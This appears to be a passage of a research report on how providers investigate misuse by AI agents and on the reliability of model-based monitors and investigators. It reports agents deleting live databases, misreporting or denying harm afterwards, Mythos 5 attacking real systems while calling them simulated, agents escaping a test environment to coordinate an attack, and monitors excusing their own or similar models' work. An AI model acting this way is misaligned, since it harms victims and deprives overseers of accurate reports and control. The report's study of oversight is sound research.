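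When Anthropic tested a new automatic monitor on the Mythos 5 log, the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the attack. An investigator should therefore establish what happened from the commands and results before reading the model's explanation.

Restarting a model from the log can also show how typical its decision was. Another Claude model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. A provider can test its model this way, but not the customer who gave the instructions.

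Confessions also need checking, because models sometimes accept blame for faults that don't exist. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) accused agents of faults in work that was correct. The agents could find evidence supporting their work but nothing that settled the accusation. Claude Sonnet 5 at least partly accepted the blame in 3.5 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41 per cent and Qwen 3.5 9B in 68.7 per cent. If half of all accusations were true and a model admitted every true one, then at these rates 97 per cent of Sonnet 5's admissions would be true, but only 71 per cent of Sol's. In two of the models, a rule that agents must have new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut the severity of false confessions by about 57 per cent.

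Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. An investigator can test that claim by checking the log for any verification before the deletion. The agent also claimed that it hadn't understood the command, which is much harder to test.

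A model asked to explain another system's decision may produce a fluent justification even when the decision was wrong. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had three older models explain the decisions of a program that adjusted electricity generation. When the program chose wrongly, the models justified its choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases (20 cases per model).

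The log is usually better evidence than any of these accounts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, but none involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. However, the list can include only discovered incidents, and a successful erasure would be harder to discover. Logs may also contain text written to mislead their reader. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer its interpretation.

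In the contractor's case, the investigator could safely write in the file that the agent described the transfer as a backup. Before writing that it was a backup, the investigator should check whether the user asked for one, whether the outside address belongs to a backup service and whether the agent had used that address before.

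## Do models miss or excuse what similar models do?

Suppose the provider gives the contractor's log to the same model that ran the contractor's coding agent. The investigator reads the command to send the customer archive, accepts that it was a backup and clears the agent. That verdict could be wrong for at least three reasons. The investigator may share the agent's blind spot and find the mistake reasonable because it would have made it too. It may be lenient because it treats the agent's work as its own. Or the two may be coordinating, so the investigator recognises the misuse and deliberately leaves it out of the case file.

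Leniency, a shared blind spot and coordination can all result in the same missed case, but experiments can help to tell them apart. To test for leniency, researchers keep the commands the same and change only who appears to have issued them. A lenient investigator will change its verdict, while one with a shared blind spot will clear the commands whoever issued them, even though a sufficiently different model will detect the problem. Coordination is much harder to establish because it requires evidence that the investigator detected the misuse, such as private reasoning that mentions it and a finding that doesn't. These comparisons make sense only if the log contains enough evidence to settle the case, since otherwise even a careful, unrelated investigator should abstain.

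### Leniency towards their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested leniency directly. They had models rate how correct or risky an action was, such as a change to a program or an email with an attachment, and varied only where the action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

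The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Every model rated its own work as safer or more correct in at least some settings.

For program repairs, the researchers could check the ratings by running the software's tests. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen working repair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one (AUROC). This was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version, where the model rated its work in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken repairs, which are the ones a monitor has to catch.

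The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve code in which the model had followed a planted instruction to do something unsafe. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, and 0 when the leak was its own. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

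Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest within the same turn. The results on program repairs fit that conclusion, but approvals of insecure code rose most in the previous-turn version, so waiting for the next message before asking for a review does not protect against the bias.

Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. When the code appeared in a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, another model or nobody. Removing the agent's name from a log would therefore probably achieve little. Letting one model reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Moving the log to a new conversation avoids most of the problem, and investigators that receive stored logs usually read them in a new conversation already. The danger is greater when a provider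 asks the agent itself, at the end of a session, whether it did anything wrong. This is tempting because it is simple and takes little extra compute, as the model has already processed the whole conversation.

The bias can also make a monitor look better in tests than it is in use. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of saved outputs from other models, because they can label the set once and reuse it. But the bias was much weaker, and often absent, when a model rated another model's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the rater's own. On saved repairs from another model, the AUROC remained 0.99 in both versions that presented the repairs as the rater's own.

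Suppose a provider blocks every repair that its monitor rates below 5 out of 10, because broken repairs in its test collection score about 3. If the monitor rates its own broken repairs three points higher, many of them will pass, and the provider won't have seen the problem in testing. The test collection needs to include work that the monitor has just produced.

The paper's text attributes both the 0.99 and the 0.89 to Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the gap may reflect differences between the two models. The general result doesn't depend on this comparison, because each model also rated work by all the others, and the inflation was again concentrated on models' own work. A bigger limitation is that the tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in a session with hundreds of actions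 is unknown.

### Making the same mistakes

A new conversation won't help if the investigator and the agent are wrong about the same thing. For example, both might believe that a command only copies files within the contractor's network, when it actually sends them outside.

To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, it isn't enough to count how often they agree. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they will match in 82 per cent by chance. A standard measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

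*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases in which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability each model gave each answer. They applied it to the answers of 130 models from a public leaderboard to multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not seem to explain much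 of this trend.

In a second experiment, nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41 per cent.

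Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared mistakes could produce the same effect without favouritism. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake, whoever wrote the answer. The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from shared mistakes and how much from a preference for familiar answer styles. It also used models from early 2025 or before, and exam questions instead of logs, so it is evidence of a general tendency but can't be used to estimate how strongly models' errors correlate in misuse investigations.

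### What a second investigator adds

Even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of a second opinion. If two investigators miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of real cases, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

If two investigators each miss 10 per cent of real cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same case 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. Among 1,000 real cases, both would miss 55 instead of 10, so the second investigator would catch only 45 of the 100 cases the first one missed, instead of 90.

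A provider might also use the second investigator to protect innocent customers, by acting only against accounts that both investigators flag as guilty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are guilty, and each investigator misses 10 per cent of the guilty accounts and flags 10 per cent of the innocent ones.

| Arrangement | Guilty accounts accused | Innocent accounts accused | Guilty share of accusations |
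|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Two, independent errors | 81 | 99 | 45.0% |
| Two, error correlation of 0.5 | about 86 | about 545 | 13.6% |
| Two, identical errors | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

(Assumed figures, with the same correlation for guilty and innocent accounts.)

If the two investigators' errors are independent, the second clears nine in ten of the innocent customers whom the first would have accused. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second clears fewer than half, and most of the accounts that both accuse are still innocent. Reviewers who assumed independence would trust these joint accusations far too much.

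### Would an investigator from another company help?

Giving the same model the log in a new conversation should avoid most of the self-attribution bias. Using a second investigator from another vendor should too, but it is more expensive and involves sending customers' records to a competitor.

Using an investigator from another developer may also reduce shared errors. But Goel and colleagues found the trend between models from different developers, so a different developer is weak evidence of different mistakes.

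In their study of missing citation tables, Yun and colleagues tested two investigators, Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's Luna. Without the table, both gave the same unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases, and the answer happened to be true each time. A provider that treated agreement between different vendors' models as confirmation would have recorded all 11 answers as established facts.

Luna's 12 true guesses and Sonnet's 22 came from the same 28 cases, so about nine would have coincided even if the two sets had been unrelated. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the two models reason alike. Both may simply have picked the only plausible record. That possibility is also a reason not to count their agreement as evidence, because neither model had seen the record that would settle the case.

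Replacing the citation labels with random ones reduced the shared answers of this kind from 11 to 8, and supplying the table reduced them to none. Here, the provider would have gained more from finding the missing record than from using another vendor's model. But all the shared answers were true, so the count doesn't measure how often the two models would make the same false accusation.

A provider should choose its second investigator by testing which cases the pair misses together, because the more accurate candidate isn't always the better choice. Suppose the first investigator misses 10 per cent of cases. If the second also misses 10 per cent, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent of cases. If the second misses 15 per cent but the correlation is only 0.1, both miss about 2.6 per cent. To estimate these figures, the provider would need many cases with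 known answers, including subtle ones, because easy cases would produce too few misses to compare.

### Are the models working together?

A monitor that is lenient toward its own work can appear to be colluding. Khullar and colleagues found this leniency in models they considered very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that leniency isn't decisive evidence of scheming and can occur even when scheming has been ruled out. When a monitor misses a case, a provider should therefore start with simple experiments, such as repeating the review in a new conversation or with a different model.

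Agents can act together in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on site for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so investigators may need to check logs against other records.

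This shows that many agents can cooperate on a harmful task, but it isn't evidence that an investigator would cover for the agent it investigates. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in the four incidents it disclosed, but each run involved a single agent, so there was little opportunity for any.

Finding out what an investigator privately recognises would require some evidence from inside the model. Anthropic looked for such evidence in Claude Mythos 5, the suspect in its most serious case, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The model's reasoning explicitly referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 points. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the translation contained a sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things. Accusing an investigator of knowingly hiding misuse would require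 stronger evidence.

### When a company investigates its own model

Anthropic's incidents are a good test of self-investigation because the company published two accounts of them, six weeks apart. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity exercises for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and identified three incidents by the next day. The company worked with Irregular, the partner that had built the exercises. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

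An AI agent decided what to search for and where, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. The search seems to have missed the incident because it didn't cover those runs. Nothing suggests that a model read the incident and excused it.

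Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the process misses, and Claude could not catch any in the transcripts that the first scan left out.

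Anthropic also ran its monitors on the original three incidents to see which would have caught them. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and reviewed logs after the event. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results.

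The monitor could recognise the harm, so a simple shared blind spot can't explain the miss. Leniency towards a related model isn't established either, because Anthropic doesn't report how another company's monitor would have judged the same log, or how its own monitor would have judged another company's agent. Having each company's monitor read logs from both companies' agents would show whether either monitor is unusually lenient towards its own company's agent.

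Mythos 5 could also interpret most of the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed each command's result on its own to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79 per cent of the results. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified new evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model could ignore. Still, the result fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that starting a new conversation can matter more than switching to a different model.

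Hiding the suspect's reasoning from the monitor isn't a complete solution, because the reasoning can contain evidence the monitor needs. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's systems. The Opus 4.8 monitor caught it, but probably only because the research model's reasoning mentioned the harm. A provider would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate when the results differ.

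Two monitors from one company can also have different weaknesses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a classifier that judges each action before it happens. Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The Opus 4.8 monitor missed Mythos 5 but caught the research model. Neither covered all three incidents alone, but together they would have. Three incidents are too few to estimate how correlated the monitors' errors are, but the result suggests that a monitor's task and instructions can matter as much as its maker.

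Changing the model would not remove the company's interest in the outcome. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which was the more comfortable reading for the company that had trained the models. In September, it corrected this and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models instead. Anthropic says the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This is plausible, and the company deserves credit for correcting itself publicly. But the September analysis relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence, and staff could not check every classification. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is consistently too lenient distorts the absolute rates more than the differences between them.

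Outsiders also found a case that wasn't among Anthropic's four, from a July test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic judged this behaviour severe and dishonest. It had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, so an assessment based only on those would have made the model's behaviour look less serious.

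Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This wider access is valuable because the first search overlooked relevant transcripts. If METR could see only the runs Anthropic had already identified, it could correct the company's interpretation but would have little chance of finding another missed case.

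A separate METR review, published in October, was based on much narrower access. It covered one part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which also contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. They could judge whether the company's argument followed from its stated evidence, but they could not search the logs for evidence that the company and its models had missed.

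## How can a finding be checked before anyone acts on it?

Checking a finding against the evidence takes several methods because each can settle only certain questions. A program can confirm that a quoted command appears in the cited record. A second reader can judge whether the command supports the investigator's interpretation. Running the agent again with one thing changed can test what caused it to act. The checks are best done in that order, so that no one spends time interpreting a command that isn't in the record.

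In the contractor's case, a program would find the command to send the archive and, two lines later, the failed connection. A second reader could judge whether the account's earlier questions look like preparation for a theft or ordinary security work. Rerunning the agent without the web page it had read could show whether a planted instruction prompted the attempted transfer. Even if all three checks went well, they might not show whether the account's owner meant to steal anything, because that may depend on a contract the provider has never seen.

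### Looking up the records

Yun and colleagues wrote a short matching program that looked up values and citation labels without error in cases where two language models guessed. A program can also protect the evidence during an investigation. In AIDA, a system of arguing agents built by Tsegai and colleagues, language models search the logs only through an ordinary program. One agent requests a search, and the program runs it and stores either the matching records or a note that the search found nothing or failed. A reader can then tell whether "no sign of data theft" rests on a completed search or a failed one.

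A lookup can confirm that a record exists, but it can't establish what the record means. The false accusations that Anand and colleagues examined were based on alarming file names, which a lookup would have confirmed because the files were real.

### Asking a second reader

In one of AIDA's cases, an account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The first agent called this an attack, with 95 per cent stated confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The second agent objected that no login had failed, that none came from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The third agent, the judge, correctly closed the alert.

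All 31 of the judge's corrections in the main test cleared harmless alerts in this way, and none caught an attack that the first agent had dismissed. In the second set of logs, the only missed attack got past all three agents. The first searched for a web address that appeared just once and found nothing except the original alert, and the other two accepted that result. A second reader who sees only what the first one collected can spot a weak accusation, but has little chance of noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. Giving the second reader a list of the records that a complete investigation should contain would help. Choosing a reader from another vendor doesn't solve this problem, since it would be missing the same records.

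The agent that raises objections to a finding shouldn't also decide whether to escalate it. When Tsegai and colleagues let that agent decide, it wrongly escalated nine of 246 harmless alerts, while the full system wrongly escalated one.

### Comparing the activity with what is normal

A reader also needs to know what is normal for the machine or account. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports from OCR-APT, an earlier system that uses a language model to write up attacks. OCR-APT had described routine server housekeeping as hostile, such as reporting vmstat, a standard monitoring tool, as reconnaissance, and a scheduled backup job as an attempt to gain higher privileges and keep a foothold on the machine.

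Their own system, ANCHOR, gives the investigator a description of normal activity and a running case record. It works in four steps:

1. A detector learns from several days of harmless activity, picks out unusual 15-minute windows and links those that share the same rare behaviour.
2. A language model examines the activity around one program at a time. It also receives examples of how programs normally interact on that system and a list of high-risk file operations.
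3. If the model finds the activity "suspicious", it looks again with a profile of each file, program and address involved. If any of them has no profile, the system upgrades the activity to "highly suspicious" automatically.
4. Only highly suspicious activity enters the case record, which the model reads when it examines later windows.

Zheng and colleagues tested ANCHOR on six public datasets from DARPA exercises in 2018 and 2019, in which experts attacked FreeBSD, Linux and Android machines while harmless activity continued. They counted how many known traces of each attack, such as files and addresses, ANCHOR recovered, and how many it also assigned to the right stage of the attack. They compared ANCHOR with OCR-APT on two of the datasets.

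| Dataset | Model | Traces found, ANCHOR | Traces found, OCR-APT | Right stage, ANCHOR | Right stage, OCR-APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, 2018 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| FreeBSD, 2018 | GPT-4o-mini | 14 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Linux, 2018 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Linux, 2018 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

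Across all six datasets, ANCHOR found 54 of 84 traces and placed 31 in the right stage. It did worst on the Android data, where it found 10 of 32. The researchers also gave the same investigator the output of five other detectors (Orthrus, Kairos, MAGIC, Flash and VELOX). The investigator found the most traces with ANCHOR's own detector on four datasets, and that detector tied for the most on a fifth.

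Much of the improvement seems to come from the added context. On the 2018 FreeBSD data, the model found 7 of the 16 traces when it had neither the description of normal activity nor the case record, and 14 when it had both. Examples of normal interactions produced the largest single gain.

Zheng and colleagues report error rates for the detector, which missed 3 of 51 windows that contained an attack and selected 36 of 1,203 that did not. They give no rate of false accusations in the finished reports, but one case study allows a partial estimate. The detector selected 23 windows, of which 12 contained a labelled attack, and the model included 14 of the 23 in its account of the attack. The account therefore included at least two of the 11 harmless windows.

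ANCHOR's third step would be risky in a misuse investigation because it treats an unfamiliar object as a sign of guilt, and much of what a new customer does is unfamiliar. When a profile is missing, it would be better to look further or abstain. The case record also lets an early mistake keep affecting the investigation, because the model interprets each later window using what it has already accepted.

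### Running the incident again

An investigator needs an experiment to find out why an agent acted. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds publicly reported incidents offline and puts agents in the same situation again. Each rebuilt incident has a matched control, a copy that lacks only the reported cause.

One of the incidents happened in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The report blamed a database that development work shared with the live site. In the rebuilt version, an agent that runs the ordinary tests to check its work wipes 1,206 records from the shared database. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard *H* on a given model is

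*τ* = Pr[harm | do(*H*)] − Pr[harm | do(¬*H*)],

where "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard. Five models wiped the data in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Language models carry out most of the tasks in ROGUE-AI, and each has a narrow job. Some search for reports and compare them with the most detailed source available. This comparison led to corrections in 76 of 253 records and found two that their sources contradicted. One of the two was a news story about an AI agent that had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Another model records the report's claim and links each part to a sentence in the source, and a builder then creates the replication.

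A model from another vendor checks that ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard, and that the control version of the build changes nothing but the hazard. A program then compares the files, tools and instructions of the incident and control versions. It also runs a scripted reckless agent, which must cause harm in the incident version and never in the control. In a trial with 26 builds, these reviews and checks rejected all eight faulty builds, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. A Claude agent had decided which builds were faulty, so the trial partly measured agreement between models.

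After each session, code inspects the files, payments and messages to decide whether harm occurred. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A fixed program also can't be persuaded by a fluent explanation. However, a model wrote the program, and if that model misunderstood the original report, the program's definition of harm could be wrong.

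The five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, generally ran each version three times. Each model repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of incident sessions and at most 1 per cent of control sessions. This difference is strong evidence that the hazards caused most of the harm in the rebuilt incidents.

Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of its 108 replications. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because a replication counted as a success if a single session was harmful. In the main runs, 57 replications (53 per cent) met that standard, and 32 of those showed a statistically significant difference from the control. Of the 39 that succeeded later, 23 were reproduced by older or weaker models without any change to the replication, and 16 succeeded in later rounds, for example after a builder allowed more turns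 or added a detail of the product.

The result for any one incident also depends on who builds the replication. GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The two sets produced similar amounts of harm overall, but their results on whether the incident reproduced matched in only 6 of the 11 cases.

### What a successful replication leaves open

A successful replication shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm in agents like those tested, but not that it did so in the original event. Few reports name the model involved, and the result can depend on the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted no data in 60 further sessions of the Replit replication. Most reports also leave out the earlier conversation, which may have contained another cause.

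Sometimes investigators can rebuild only part of an event. For the attack on Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues tested how the agents began to cooperate. They gave 70 agents tasks, half of which were impossible without a key that another agent held. When the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for it there. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted. The result supports one step of the published account, but the experiment didn't include the escape from the test environment or the attack itself.

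A failed replication doesn't prove the report wrong. If none of 15 sessions causes harm, the true rate of harm in that set-up could still be about 20 per cent.

A provider can run a better experiment than an outsider because it can restart the actual session from the log, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Wang and colleagues restarted 208 harmful sessions from their own tests just before the harmful step. They let the same model choose again five times with nothing changed, then five times with each edit, making one edit at a time. An edit counted as a cause if it at least halved the harm, the 95 per cent confidence intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note of the same length had no such effect. With five repeats, only a fall from five harmful choices to none meets that standard, so the test probably missed some causes.

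At least one edit removed the harm in 118 sessions. Removing the task's request for the step, or the task's pressure, worked in 63 sessions, and removing an attacker's text worked in 13. More than one edit worked in 62 sessions, so a case file that lists only one cause may omit others.

If the contractor's agent sends the archive in all five reruns with the web page and in none without it, the planted instruction seems to have been necessary for the transfer in that session. But the contractor could have written the page or known what it contained. ROGUE-AI excludes incidents in which a malicious owner directed the agent, so it doesn't address this problem. Its finding that 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker therefore can't be used to estimate how many users are innocent.

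### Testing the investigator with known cases

These checks apply to one case at a time. A provider can learn how often its investigator is wrong by mixing cases with known answers into the live work.

Forensic laboratories already check their work with made-up cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center that adds imitations of real cases to the normal workflow. It covers six sections, including digital evidence, and runs alongside the annual tests required for accreditation. The tests need to be secret because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may inflate accuracy for this reason. A model might also recognise a test, for instance if every planted account is a day old.

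For a misuse investigator, the planted cases should include an authorized security tester, an account with a stolen key, an agent that obeyed an injected instruction and a log missing the decisive record. Innocent cases that look suspicious are as important as guilty ones. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports that a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and disrupted the system by repeatedly trying to repair it. The project's operator checked tests by recreating known failures and confirming that the tests caught them. Wang and colleagues checked one of ROGUE-AI's checks in a similar way. They planted 80 sentences that didn't belong in the replications, and the check caught 66.

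Someone outside the investigation must know which cases are planted, so that none leads to a real police report. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to calibrating an instrument, where failing undermines any claim of accuracy but passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field. AI companies don't appear to have published results from planted cases in live misuse investigations, though they may run such tests privately.

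The provider should also run some cases several times and compare the verdicts case by case. A few runs may give a poor estimate. One of ROGUE-AI's replications caused harm in one of three sessions at first and then in 12 of 30.

Agreement between runs shows that a verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. A majority vote of three GPT-4.1 investigations missed 54.2 per cent of attacks. Disagreement between runs is still a good reason to send a case to a person.

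Tests of an investigator should score abstentions separately from wrong answers. Suppose two investigators each receive 200 planted cases. One answers all of them and gets 20 wrong. The other answers 120, gets four wrong and abstains on 80. The second makes fewer false statements (2 per cent of all cases instead of 10) but gives fewer correct answers (58 per cent instead of 90). A single accuracy figure would count its 80 abstentions as errors, while an error rate alone would make it look better for avoiding hard cases. The provider also needs to know how many of the 80 cases could have been settled from the records, which it can ensure by deciding this for each case when it designs them.

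Forensic science offers another reason to keep the scores separate. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found that examiners often gave inconclusive answers, and that these answers were mild evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns, and so of innocence. The paper argues that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of model investigators. Until somebody does, a provider shouldn't treat "cannot tell" as a weak accusation.

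### Estimating how many cases the investigator missed

Planted cases reveal only the kinds of error that their designers anticipated. To find other kinds, people can fully investigate a random sample of the flags that the model dismissed.

In an invented example, an investigator receives 10,000 flags. It passes on 2,000, of which people confirm 150 as real misuse, and dismisses 8,000. Reviewers draw 400 dismissals at random and find two real cases. If *D* is the number of dismissals, *n* the size of the sample and *m* the number of real cases in it, the estimated number of missed cases is

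*D* × *m*/*n* = 8,000 × 2/400 = 40.

The estimated detection rate is then 150/(150 + 40), or 79 per cent. But this estimate is based on only two cases, so the range matters more.

| Dismissals checked | Misuse found | Estimated missed cases | 95% range | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0–2,220 | 6–100% |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0–76 | 66–100% |
| 400 | 2 | 40 | 11–144 | 51–93% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40 | 22–73 | 67–87% |

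(Assumed figures, with Wilson intervals.)

A small spot check can establish little, as the first row shows. In the study of clinical notes, a clinician reviewed ten claimed omissions that a panel had rejected and found no mistakes, a result compatible with an error rate of up to 27.8 per cent.

Some dismissals will remain unclear even after a full investigation. If the reviewers in the example can't settle six of the 400, the estimate ranges from 40 missed cases if all six are innocent to 160 if all six are misuse. The provider should publish both figures.

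It can also examine more of the dismissals that are most likely to be wrong, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of all dismissals. Dismissals made after a search found nothing are good candidates, because they were wrong roughly twice as often as other dismissals in the five set-ups that Tsegai and colleagues compared.

Using another model for the re-examination would save money but could distort the estimate. In the clinical study, a model audited 40 of the panel's rejections and judged three to be mistaken. The clinician reviewed ten rejections, including those three, and disagreed with the model on all three.

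AI companies seem to publish few, if any, estimates of this kind for misuse investigations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers may dismiss a flag as low risk, and a random sample would test those decisions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the main US clearing house for child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but that count can't show how many reports were mistaken or how many cases went unnoticed.

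One case shows how a provider may learn of its errors when checks don't catch them. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained how the company had handled the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and people reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. The company later made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the person's name became public.

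When a provider changes its criteria, it could apply the new ones to a sample of old decisions as well as to new flags. O'Leary's letter committed OpenAI to reviewing its detection thresholds periodically, but it doesn't mention re-examining flags that reviewers have already dismissed. Changing the thresholds would change how many accounts get flagged.

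## What does human sign-off add?

People at OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account before the company banned it. But "a person reviewed it" can mean three different things, and each kind of review catches different mistakes. In the contractor's case, someone who reads the evidence opens the log and sees that the connection timed out. Someone who reads the investigator model's summary sees that the account sent the archive, according to the model, and can't tell that this is false. Someone who approves the recommendation to suspend the account can judge only whether suspension is a reasonable response to what the summary describes.

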